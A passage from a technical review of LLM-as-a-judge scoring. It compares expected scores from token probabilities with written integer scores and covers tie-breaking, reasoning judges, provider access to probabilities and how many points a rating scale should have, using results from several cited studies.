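Rounding the mean loses more than half of the accuracy gain in every column, and all of it for GPT-4o on MT-Bench. Still, the most probable score is the least accurate option in three of the four columns, so it is a poor default even for a developer who needs whole numbers. The risk-averse mean is at best 0.6 points more accurate than the plain mean and at worst 0.1 points less accurate. That difference is too small to recommend it on accuracy alone, though it may suit uses where a bad response hurts more than a good one helps.

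### Agreement with the judge's own comparisons

*TrustJudge* considers the question in terms of consistency and proves that expected scores can separate responses whose integer scores tie, such as the pair with expected scores of 4.4 and 3.6. Only an experiment can show whether these differences are meaningful.

The experiment measures how often a judge's scores conflict with its own direct comparisons, using 10,800 pairs of responses to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts. A conflict occurs when the response with the higher score doesn't win the comparison, or when the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge and integer scores from 1 to 5, 23.32% of pairs conflicted. The full method, which averages over a 100-point scale, reduced this to 14.89%. G-EVAL-style averaging reduced it to 15.77%, so averaging accounts for most of the improvement.

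Normalised averaging on the original five-point scale also reduced conflicts, from 23.32% to 17.08% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 27.95% to 25.50% for GPT-4o, and only from 24.35% to 24.03% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Part of any such reduction comes simply from breaking ties. A tie in the scores counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even choosing between tied responses by coin flip would remove about half of those conflicts. Consistent scores can also be wrong, so *TrustJudge* checked which method's score was nearer to a human-verified reference score. On the five-point scale, its method's score was nearer between 45% and 57% of the time, depending on the judge, which is no clear advantage. That test is somewhat unfair to expected scores, because the references are whole numbers, which a fractional score can almost never match exactly.

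Another test used the scores to choose preferred and rejected responses for preference training. When a GPT-4o judge compared the trained models' answers with a reference model's, using averaged 100-point scores instead of five-point integers raised the win rate from 20.93% to 24.16% for a Llama model and from 15.09% to 18.76% for a Qwen model. The scale and the averaging changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either one. Wang and colleagues didn't test training.

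### Evidence from newer judges

Most of the judges above date from 2024 or earlier, but ties still occur in more recent work. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 evaluators of research ideas. Those that had to write integers often gave equal scores to more than 40–60% of pairs, while models trained to output decimals tied far less often.

The closest replication on a newer judge comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, grade responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, then averaged the four grades. The average of four integer grades can take 17 values, but 14.7% of 60,829 pairs still tied. No pairs tied when they used expected scores, which are averages over the judge's score probabilities.

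Their accuracy figures for the same pairs are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the integer figure leaves out ties. The preferred response got the strictly higher score in 76.70% of pairs with expected scores and 75.36% with integers. If both are shares of all pairs, giving half a point for each tie would raise the integers to 82.7%, well ahead of the expected scores. But if the two methods agreed on the pairs that the integers separated, the expected scores would have broken more than nine in ten of the ties the wrong way, which is hard to believe. If the 75.36% leaves out ties, the integers get 71.6% under the half-point rule, and the expected scores are ahead. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often averaging broke the ties correctly.

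Researchers routinely use expected scores in some areas. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade how safe and how coherent responses are from 0 to 100, and averages the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities. If the judge assigns 60% to 30 and 40% to 40, the score is 34.

### Unequal steps

The usual objection to averaging is that it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An even split between 3 and 5 gets the same average as putting all the probability on 4. But the split should score higher if a 5 is rare and far better than a 4, and lower if a 3 is a serious failure.

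The objection applies only when one response is more likely than the other to get a high score and also more likely to get a low one. The response at 4.4 beats the one at 3.6 however the steps are spaced, because all of its probability is on scores of 4 and above, while all of the other's is on scores of 4 and below.

The probability of superiority uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them, so comparing it with the expected score tests whether unequal steps harm ranking. In the table above, the two methods' accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other in every column, so unequal steps did little harm to ranking on those benchmarks. The probability of superiority could replace the expected score where spacing is a serious worry, but it compares two responses and doesn't give each one its own score.

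Training algorithms that average rewards or use the size of the gaps between them need scores that are correctly spaced as well as correctly ordered. Switching back to integers would not solve the problem, because the algorithms would treat every one-point gap as the same difference in quality, which it may not be.

### Split judgments

If the judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, the expected score is 3, a grade to which it assigns zero probability. The integer score is hardly better, since a tiny difference in probability determines whether it is 1 or 5. The risk-averse mean is 1.6, which is at least low enough to signal the risk of a 1.

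Such splits were rare on the nine-point scale. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to add to a distribution to give it a single peak, as a share of the new total. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 need 0.1 added to the middle, so the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The share averaged about 0.01 for GPT-4o and no more than 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a 99-point scale, it averaged above 0.35 for both, largely because judges put more probability on round numbers.

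The spread of GPT-4o's score distribution correlated weakly (0.24) with how much human voters disagreed about the same MT-Bench comparison. A developer could therefore record the spread next to the expected score and send the cases with the widest spread to a person.

### Distorted and overconfident probabilities

The probabilities may also reflect a bias toward certain digits. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, prompted five small open models for random numbers within the scoring range. Llama and Prometheus tended to produce the highest numbers, Gemma tended to produce numbers at both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce 1. They then corrected the score probabilities by raising those of digits that a model underused and lowering those of digits it overused.

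When the random-number prompt also described the grading task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores by 3.6 to 9.6 points out of 100 on three of four tasks. Much of the largest gain, on sentence similarity, came from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 7 to 47. The other four judges improved by about 2 points on average on that task. On the fourth task, grading the helpfulness of model responses, the correction made almost no difference.

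Digit bias affects the written score as well as the average, because both come from the same probabilities. Suppose a judge would put 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, but a bias doubles the weight of 5. The probabilities become 43% and 57%, so the average moves from 4.4 to 4.57, while the written score jumps from 4 to 5. Digit bias is a reason to check the probabilities, but not a reason to prefer the written score.

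Averaging changes the score very little when the judge is very confident. Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, found that the models tested put nearly 100% on one answer, so expected and integer scores were almost identical. Zawistowski flattened the distribution by dividing the model's raw token scores (logits) by 10 before converting them to probabilities. For example, if a judge puts 99.9% on 4 and 0.1% on 5, this changes the probabilities to about 67% and 33% and moves the expected score from 4.001 to 4.33.

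On SummEval, this raised the correlation with human relevance ratings from 0.457 to 0.555 for Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, and from 0.064 to 0.284 for the smaller Mistral. Much of Mistral's gain came simply from reducing the effect of option order. The prompt offered the grades as lettered options, and averaging the results of two prompts with the options in opposite orders raised the integer score's correlation to 0.245. The same averaging raised the flattened expected score's correlation only to 0.295.

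### Fractions and audits

An average score of 3.87 is harder to explain than a 4 because no anchor describes it and the judge never wrote it. None of these experiments tested whether people audit fractional scores less well, so this objection rests on common sense, but it has some force when someone may later dispute a decision based on the score.

Fractional scores can also look more precise than the judge is. *TrustJudge* allows two responses with nearly equal scores to count as tied, and recommends a small tolerance. Rounding to whole numbers is much coarser and loses most of the gain in accuracy, as the table of methods shows. Storing the integer score and the probabilities alongside the expected score avoids that loss. A program can then rank by the expected score, and an auditor can see that 3.87 meant a probable 4 with some chance of a 3.

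## How can an average score be obtained when the judge reasons first or hides its probabilities?

Reading an expected score from one call works best when the judge writes its score immediately and the provider returns the token probabilities. Many current judges reason before they score, and several providers return no probabilities. Averaging repeated gradings of the same response works in both cases but costs more.

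### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

A judge that reasons first writes a reasoning trace, then computes the score probabilities. If the trace concludes that the response deserves a 4, the judge will almost certainly give a 4, even if the case was doubtful at the start. Another run might have noticed a different flaw and ended at 3, so the uncertainty appears as variation between traces.

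Suppose 60% of a judge's traces lead firmly to a 4 and 40% to a 5. The average over traces is 4.4, but the probabilities after any one trace give almost exactly 4 or 5. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a trace + variance between traces

One call shows only the first part, which is close to zero here. The whole variance of 0.24 lies between traces.

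Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench from 0.103 of the scale's range to 0.039, or from roughly 0.8 points to 0.3 on their nine-point scale. When they used expected scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, all of which involved numeric grading. The pattern did not hold for prompts that asked the judge to name the better response.

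*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same effect in a judge with four possible verdicts, one of them for conflicting evidence. The reply format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict token only copied a decision already made there. A tiny probability for "conflicting" therefore doesn't show that the judge never considered it.

Skipping the reasoning can make integer scores less accurate, though. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars, using only titles and abstracts, and compared the grades with the average quality score that each article's department received in the UK's national research assessment. Integer scores correlated better with these averages when the prompt left room for discussion than when it asked for the score alone. Expected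 scores from the score-only prompt more than made up the difference. They had the highest correlation of any method in 24 of 34 fields, which held 98% of the articles, although the improvement was small.

### Does this hold for reasoning models?

When a judge reasons before scoring, nearly all of the probability can fall on one score. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate videos from 1 to 5 and measured how much of the probability on the five scores went to the likeliest one. With thinking enabled, that share was close to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni. With minimal or no thinking, the probabilities were more spread out.

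The advice to skip reasoning is less well supported. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that judges are more accurate with thinking than without it, even when the non-thinking judges get examples, rubrics or reference answers. The thinking judges were also more consistent (about 91% against 85%) when the test introduced features known to bias judges. Wang and colleagues used older models without this kind of reasoning training, which may explain the difference. A fair test would compare a model's expected score without thinking to the average of several reasoned gradings, using the same total compute.

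### Finding the score among the tokens

Thelwall and Yang limited replies to five tokens so that the first number would be the grade and not part of a discussion. In one reply, "Score: 3*", the digit is the fourth token, so the program has to scan for it. At that position, the provider returned log probabilities of −0.0032 for "3", −5.75 for "2" and −9.88 for "4". Exponentiating these gives probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005, and weighting each score by its probability gives an expected score of 2.997.

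Scores of 10 or more can break this method because some models write a number such as 10 digit by digit rather than as one token. Suppose such a judge is 70% likely to write 10 and 30% likely to write 9. A program that reads only the first digit assigns the 70% to a score of 1 and calculates an average of 3.4 instead of 9.7. If the judge writes 10, the probabilities at the next position show how the 70% divides between 1 and 10. If it writes 9, the program needs another call to get that split.

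Providers also cap how many alternative tokens they return. Thelwall and Yang could get five per position in April 2025, while *Auditing the Judge* mentions a cap of 20 in a commercial service. Scores missing from the returned list can shift the average by at most their total probability times the width of the range. If their total probability is 2%, the error is at most 0.08 points on a scale of 1 to 5 and 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

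Some of the probability goes to other ways of writing the same answer, such as "three" or a digit with a space before it. *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all tokens for the same verdict before rescaling. A low total before rescaling can mean that the program is reading the wrong position. In *Cherry-pick Override*, an attempt to get single-letter verdicts failed in this way. The leading alternatives were punctuation and word fragments, and the other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities of less than one in ten billion.

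### Which providers return probabilities?

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic returned no token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned none while reasoning was on, though GPT-5.4 returned them with reasoning off. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that return only text.

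Accounts conflict on whether Google's Gemini exposes probabilities. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) and Thelwall and Yang (2025) say its API doesn't. But Kwok and colleagues read up to 20 probabilities per position from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* reports them for two Gemini models, so at least some access exists. Liu and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and access may also depend on which Google service a program calls. Since access rules change, a developer should make a test call with the intended reasoning setting before choosing a scale.

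Asking the judge to state its probabilities, a possible workaround when the provider returns none, worked badly for Thelwall and Yang. They asked for the percentage chance of each star rating, and in the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies were the same list: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. That list gives three stars a 40% chance, but over 90% of the judge's grades for those articles were three stars. Averages based on the stated percentages also correlated much more weakly with the departmental scores than ordinary grades did.

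### Letter scales

Letters avoid the two-token problem because each can name a level with a single token. Kwok and colleagues use 20 letters for a 20-level scale, which also keeps the number of levels within the 20 probabilities they can read. If A stands for 1 and T for 20, a judge that assigns 70% probability to R and 30% to S gives an expected score of 18.3.

The order in which the prompt lists the letters can matter a great deal. Zawistowski tested a version of Mistral, a small model, on news summaries, with A as the worst grade and E as the best. The expected score's correlation with human relevance ratings was 0.44 with the letters in ascending order, 0.42 in reverse order and only 0.20 in random order.

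For fluency and coherence, reversing the list made the model choose the same letter for every summary. The expected scores still varied, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.00 for fluency and 0.06 for coherence. The lack of ties therefore doesn't prove that the fractional differences between scores carry information about quality.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Kwok and colleagues propose a two-stage workaround for judges that return only text. GPT-5.5 first compares two attempts at a command-line task, writes out its reasoning and grades both from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives the task, both attempts and GPT-5.5's reasoning, and grades the attempts on the 20-letter scale. A program calculates each attempt's expected score from Gemini's probabilities.

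Each test pair had one successful and one failed attempt, and a judge counted as correct only when it scored the successful one strictly higher. The table adds a column that gives half a point for each tie.

| Gradings averaged | GPT-5.5 integers, strictly correct | GPT-5.5 integers, tied | GPT-5.5 integers, half a point per tie | Two-stage expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
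| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Kwok and colleagues report a gain of 5.2 points from a single grading, but the gain disappears under the half-point rule. Using GPT-5.5's integer scores and breaking ties with coin flips would work as well as the workaround. The second stage seems to pass on the stronger model's judgment, since Gemini alone reached 74.7% with one grading and 77.5% with sixteen. The workaround therefore produces a fractional score for programs that need one, but there is no evidence that it improves the ranking. It also measures Gemini's uncertainty after reading one trace, which can differ from GPT-5.5's uncertainty about what to write.

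### Averaging repeated gradings

The direct way to include the doubt between traces is to grade the same response several times and average the scores. If the gradings are independent, the typical error of the average is:

standard error = standard deviation of one grading / √(number of gradings)

If a judge scores a response 4 in 60% of gradings and 5 in the rest, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.49. The standard error of the average is 0.24 after four gradings, 0.12 after sixteen and 0.05 after a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many gradings. If two responses have true averages of 4.4 and 4.2, the judge has to grade each about 40 times for the gap to be twice its standard error.

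The number of replies needed grows quickly. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) sampled about 100 replies per score to estimate the probabilities. Their dataset has 416 summaries of product reviews, rated on seven qualities, so grading it once this way takes about 291,000 replies. Thelwall and Yang note that earlier studies of journal articles used 5 to 30 gradings each.

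Averaging repeated gradings helps only if the gradings differ. At a temperature of zero, a judge nearly always picks its most probable token, so a response worth 3.8 and one worth 4.2 may both get a 4 every time. If the judge samples its replies, the first will sometimes get a 3 and the second will sometimes get a 5, so their averages will differ. This variation is a nuisance to a developer who grades each response only once.

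For example, in one pair from Kwok and colleagues' tests, two agents had rewritten a slow database query, and one had failed to check its result properly. In 100 gradings on a 1-to-5 scale, the correct attempt got the higher integer score 12 times and the two tied the other 88 times. With 16 independent gradings, the chance that at least one separates the pair is 1 − 0.88¹⁶, or 87%, and the average would then rank the correct attempt higher. The expected score from a single grading never tied, but it ranked the correct attempt higher only 69 times out of 100. These rates come from a single case study, so they won't apply generally.

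Across all the command-line tasks, averaging sixteen integer gradings cut the tie rate from 26.7% to 5.5%. Kwok and colleagues say a single expected score is as accurate as that average, but they again count ties as errors. If ties earned half credit, the average would be almost 3 percentage points more accurate than the expected score.

A developer with access to probabilities can combine the two methods by calculating the expected score for each of several gradings and averaging the results. This removes the part of the noise that comes from sampling a single score in each grading. It helps most when the judge scores immediately, and adds almost nothing when the judge's reasoning has already determined the score.

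Even when the judge writes no reasoning, its probabilities can vary between identical requests. Thelwall and Yang sent GPT-4o-mini the same request five times and got expected scores between 3.08 and 3.18, which sometimes differed even when the replies were identical. They recommend averaging five expected scores.

### When confidence is higher on errors

Probabilities can also be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. Qi and colleagues had three open Qwen3.5 judges, with thinking mode off, write an analysis and then a yes/no verdict. They took the probability of the verdict token as the judge's confidence and evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

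The AUROC values ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. They were 0.33 to 0.42 when the judges checked news summaries against their sources, so the judges tended to be more confident when wrong. They were 0.42 to 0.49 when the judges checked claims against Wikipedia, which is closer to guessing. If the same pattern holds among responses with the same verdict, using probability to break their ties would make the ranking worse. The AUROC can't confirm that, because it pools the yes and no verdicts.

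For GPT-4.1-mini, whether the probabilities helped depended heavily on the task. Its AUROC was 0.37 on the news summaries, but between 0.60 and 0.995 on seven criteria from a system that the job site Indeed uses to check generated text. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from the actual task to find out whether they help.

On the public tests, at least 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Qi and colleagues associate this with JSON-formatted replies. The written analysis could equally be the cause, because reasoning alone can narrow the distribution this much.

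A judge's internal activations may provide a better signal than its verdict probability. *Auditing the Judge* trains a small classifier on the activations of three open judges to predict which answers to mathematics problems are wrong. When a person could review only 5% of the answers, the classifier found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the verdict probability did. The classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and it did worse when applied to a different dataset.

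### Flattening the probabilities

Zawistowski's remedy for overconfidence, dividing the logits by a temperature of 10, needs no extra call. A program can get the same result by dividing the returned log-probabilities by 10 and rescaling. On news summaries, this raised the relevance correlation of SOLAR, another small open model, from 0.192 with integer scores to 0.427. SOLAR's correlation on factual consistency rose from 0.298 to 0.331, a gain too small to rule out chance.

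With only two options, flattening pulls every probability of "yes" toward 50% without changing the ranking, so it would not fix the Qwen3.5 verdicts. With three or more scores, the ranking can change because unlikely scores gain weight.

That extra weight makes missing scores a serious problem. In Thelwall and Yang's example, flattening moves the expected score from 2.997 to 2.90 if the missing score of 1 is given zero probability. But the least likely token returned had a log-probability of −19.6, and the 1 could have been almost as likely as that token. That would make no visible difference to the score before flattening, but it could lower the flattened score to 2.77.

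Flattening the probabilities also can't recover the uncertainty that comes from variation between reasoning traces. If one trace leads firmly to a 4 and another would have led to a 5, flattening the probabilities after the first trace doesn't show how often the judge would produce the second.

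## How many points should the scale have?

Adding points to a scale reduces rounding error, but the judge's own noise soon becomes the larger source of error. For a judge that writes a single integer, going from 5 points to somewhere between 10 and 20 removes most of the loss from rounding. When a program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, the number of points matters much less.

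### Rounding error and the judge's noise

Suppose a judge has an exact opinion of a response's quality and reports the nearest allowed score. If opinions fall evenly between the allowed scores, the error is equally likely to be anything from half a step down to half a step up. The average squared error is then step²/12, so the standard deviation is:

rounding error = step / √12

A 1–5 scale has four steps, each covering 25% of the range, so its rounding error is 7.2% of the range. The error is 3.2% on a 1–10 scale and 0.3% on a 0–100 scale. A yes/no criterion that responses can partly meet has an error of up to 28.9%, though a rubric adds up many such criteria.

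If rounding error is independent of the judge's noise, the two combine as follows:

total error = √(noise² + rounding error²)

Wang and colleagues measured a spread for GPT-4o of 10.3% of the range when it scored immediately and 3.9% when it explained first. These two spreads serve as example noise levels.

| Points | Step | Rounding error | Total error with 3.9% noise | Total error with 10.3% noise |
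|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 10.3% |

The total error comes within half a percentage point of its minimum with ten points for the noisier judge and about 15 for the quieter one. A step as wide as the standard deviation of the noise raises the total error by only 4%, so a convenient rule is to stop adding points once the step is that narrow. This rule gives about 11 points for the noisier judge and 27 for the quieter one. The second figure is probably too high, because the quieter judge's noise estimate of 3.9% leaves out the variation between reasoning traces.

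When scores are used for ranking, the main problem with rounding is ties. Without noise, two opinions that differ by less than one step round to the same score with probability 1 − difference/step. If they differ by 5% of the range, they tie 80% of the time on 5 points, 55% on 10, 5% on 20 and never on 101. A finer scale breaks more ties, but noise limits how often the better response comes first. With normally distributed noise, even unrounded scores would put it first only 63% of the time if the noise is 10.3%, and 82% if it is 3.9%.

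All of this assumes the judge uses the whole range. If every response to a prompt falls in the top fifth, a 1–10 scale offers only two or three scores to tell them apart. A 0–100 scale offers about 20, provided the judge uses the numbers in between.

Averaging repeated gradings weakens the case for more points, because noise lets the average fall between whole numbers. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of half a step, the average of many integer scores comes within about 0.002 steps of the true value.

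Researchers studied scale length in human raters long before language models were used as graders. Li and colleagues say that the choice of scale affects reliability and raters' behaviour, citing Preston and Colman (2000), *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, and Dawes (2008), who compared scales of 5, 7 and 10 points. They also report that people rating machine-written text tend to agree with each other more on continuous or fine-grained scales than on yes/no or coarse ones. That fits the rounding calculation, but it doesn't show how many points a scale can have before a language model stops benefiting from more.

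### Does the range matter by itself?

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the three scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, ran with thinking off. For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

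| Range | Human–model ICC | Average gap, as a share of the range | ICC among humans | ICC among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

They conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement but report no error bars. A rough calculation with the Fisher transformation, a standard way to put intervals on correlations, gives 95% intervals of 0.80–0.89 for 0–5, 0.74–0.86 for 0–10 and 0.79–0.88 for 0–100. Because all three scales share the same items, the differences are more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, and the gap between 0–5 and 0–10 may be real. The 0.013 gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to act on.

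The temperature check also suggests caution. Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at a temperature of 1, a larger change than any difference between ranges in the table.

The poor result for 0–10 may come from the students rather than the models. The models agreed with one another best on that range, while the students agreed with one another least. Most of the drop in the students' agreement occurred among the six men, whose ICC was 0.836 on 0–10, compared with 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100. The six women's ICC was almost the same on 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932). Each of the six models agreed less with the students on 0–10 than on 0–5, but these six results aren't independent, because every comparison used the same human scores.

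The range with the highest ICC also differed by benchmark, but each benchmark had only 25 items, too few to conclude that different tasks need different ranges. On MT-Bench, 0–10 had the highest ICC (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100), but the interval around 0.570 runs from about 0.24 to 0.78. On STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, 0–100 had the highest (0.928, against 0.905 and 0.878 for the other two ranges).

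More importantly, a judge allowed to use fractions can express the same opinion as 4.3 on 0–5 or 86 on 0–100, so the experiment is not evidence that six whole numbers work better than 101. The experiment also may not have fully separated range from granularity. The prompts for MT-Bench and for summaries mention decimals, but those for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral judgments ask only for "a single number". If the judges wrote whole numbers on those tasks, granularity changed along with range.

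A change of range can also move individual scores. After rescaling, the average judge's scores on the three ranges had an ICC of 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, and Mistral-7B's ICC on MT-Bench was 0.479. Some of that disagreement is probably re-scoring noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1, but the comparison has no repeated gradings on a single range that would show how much. Whatever the cause, a developer who changes the range shouldn't assume that a cutoff of 4 out of 5 selects the same responses as 8 out of 10.

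### Nine points against 99

Wang and colleagues varied the granularity by asking the same judges for whole-number scores from 1 to 9 and from 1 to 99. The table shows their RewardBench results when the judges scored immediately, with each tie counted as half a point.

| Judge | Method | Ties, 9 points | Ties, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Integer score | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
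| GPT-4o | Rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | Expected score | – | – | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Integer score | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected score | – | – | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The extra points nearly eliminated ties for the rounded mean and made it almost as accurate as the unrounded one. They did little for integer scores. GPT-4o's integers tied slightly more often on 99 points than on 9, while Llama's tied less often but were no more accurate. If Llama's accuracy stayed at about 84% on the pairs it had already separated on 9 points, it ordered the newly separated pairs correctly only about half the time.

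A preference for round numbers helps explain this. When GPT-4o graded MT-Bench answers on the 99-point scale after writing an explanation, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6% and each adjacent number only 0.2%. The 19 multiples of 5 therefore received about 68% of the total probability, whereas a uniform distribution would have given them 19%.

Suppose a judge assigns one response a 15% probability of an 80, 45% of an 85 and 40% of a 90, and assigns another response 40%, 45% and 15% for the same scores. Both have an integer score of 85, but their expected scores are 86.25 and 83.75, which round to 86 and 84. The average can fall on numbers the judge almost never writes, so it benefits from the extra points even when the written score doesn't.

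Newer judges seem to do the same. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a 0–100 scale, roughly as many as scoring in multiples of five would produce. Scoring in fives raises the scale's rounding error from 0.3% to about 1.4% of the range, which is still well below the 3.2% of a 1–10 scale.

The most probable score can also change when the scale gets finer, even if the judge's opinion stays the same. For example, the opinion might be a smooth probability curve with a narrow peak near 3 and a broad hump around 7. On a coarse scale, the interval around 7 contains more total probability, so the judge writes 7. On a fine scale, the point at the narrow peak is the most probable, so the written score drops to the equivalent of 3. Wang and colleagues prove that the most probable score can move this far, whereas rounding the opinion to the nearest point on the scale moves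 its mean by at most half a step.

They then measured how often switching between 9 and 99 points changed the winner of a pair. Their measure runs from 0, when every verdict stays the same, to 1, when every verdict reverses. It counts a switch to or from a tie as half a reversal before scaling. On RewardBench, the measure was 0.15 for GPT-4o's integer scores and 0.08 for its expected scores. The corresponding values for Llama were 0.20 and 0.04.

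Integer scores were more accurate on the finer scale when the judge explained first. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.1% on RewardBench and from 81.9% to 83.8% on MT-Bench. Llama's rose from 69.6% to 73.4% and from 74.9% to 77.3%. Of these tests, this one is closest to how developers use reasoning judges today, though neither model had the reasoning training of current judges. The results also suggest that the advice against fine integer scales applies mainly to judges that score without explaining first.

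A 99-point scale creates another problem for expected scores, because OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens. On RewardBench, these covered an average of 88% of the probability when GPT-4o scored immediately and more than 99% when it explained first. The missing probability may be why GPT-4o's expected scores were 1.3 points less accurate on the finer scale, while expected scores from Llama, which ran locally, were no less accurate.

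Breaking ties can also make close comparisons look more decisive than they are. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the rounded mean's squared error in predicting the average human vote rose from 0.146 to 0.182 on the finer scale, because a one-point difference out of 99 counted as a win. The error for the expected score, which takes the size of the gap into account, was almost the same on both scales (0.097 and 0.099).

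Adding options also involves a trade-off when the judge compares two responses directly. GPT-4o predicted the human vote on MT-Bench with a squared error of 0.087 when it had five options, from "much better" to "much worse", and 0.101 when it could only name a winner. But with five options, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 90.5% to 89.5%, and Llama's fell from 68.6% to 58.5%, so a weaker judge may handle the extra options badly.

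### The 20-level experiment

Kwok and colleagues present finer granularity as a general way to improve judging. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed, with both in the same prompt. When they raised a setting called G from 1 to 20, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

Kwok and colleagues don't make clear what G measures. The formula defines it as the number of score tokens, which would make it the number of points on the scale. But a one-point scale gives every attempt the same score and can't score the successful one higher, so G = 1 must mean something else.

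G most likely counts how many score probabilities the program reads. At G = 1 it would take only the most probable letter on the 20-letter scale, which gives an integer score, and at G = 20 it would average over all the letters. The paper's introduction describes scaling "the number of extracted token logits", which fits this reading. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* also says that a program can request between 1 and 20 alternatives at each position, the same range as G. If this is right, the experiment compares ways of extracting the score and keeps the number of points fixed. In one worked example, however, G = 5 clearly means a five-point scale, so G seems to have two meanings.

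Kwok and colleagues explain the accuracy gain by a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Theirs is not the within-prompt ratio used to screen judges before training. It compares the scores of the two attempts in each pair:

SNR = average score gap / standard deviation of the gap across pairs

With 16 gradings averaged, this rose from 0.775 at G = 1 to 0.786 at G = 4, 0.797 at G = 16 and 0.799 at G = 20. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order depends only on this ratio:

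accuracy = Φ(SNR)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives 78.1% for a ratio of 0.775 and 78.8% for 0.799. The better ratio therefore explains about 0.7 of the 4.4 percentage points.

Ties could account for much of the rest, because only a strictly higher score counts as correct. Kwok and colleagues don't give the tie rate at G = 1, but in their comparison of integer and expected scores on the same benchmark, averages of 16 integer gradings tied 5.5% of pairs. If that rate applies here, counting each tie as half correct would raise the starting figure from 73.1% to about 75.9%. The remaining gain would be under 2 points, and without error bars we can't tell whether it exceeds chance.

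The worked example, the database task described earlier, does change the number of points. The last column adds half a point for each tie.

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tied | Correct attempt lower | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer score, 5 points | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected score, 5 points | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected score, 20 points | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The failing agent had tested its query against an altered copy of the database. The judge mentioned this in its reasoning but described the difference mildly, for example as "slightly cleaner", and often gave both attempts a 5. Reading the probabilities raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the finer scale added 8 more. With 100 gradings per method, the standard error of that second gain is about 6 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. The table also lacks results for integer scores on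 a 20-point scale, which would show whether a finer scale can break the ties without access to probabilities.

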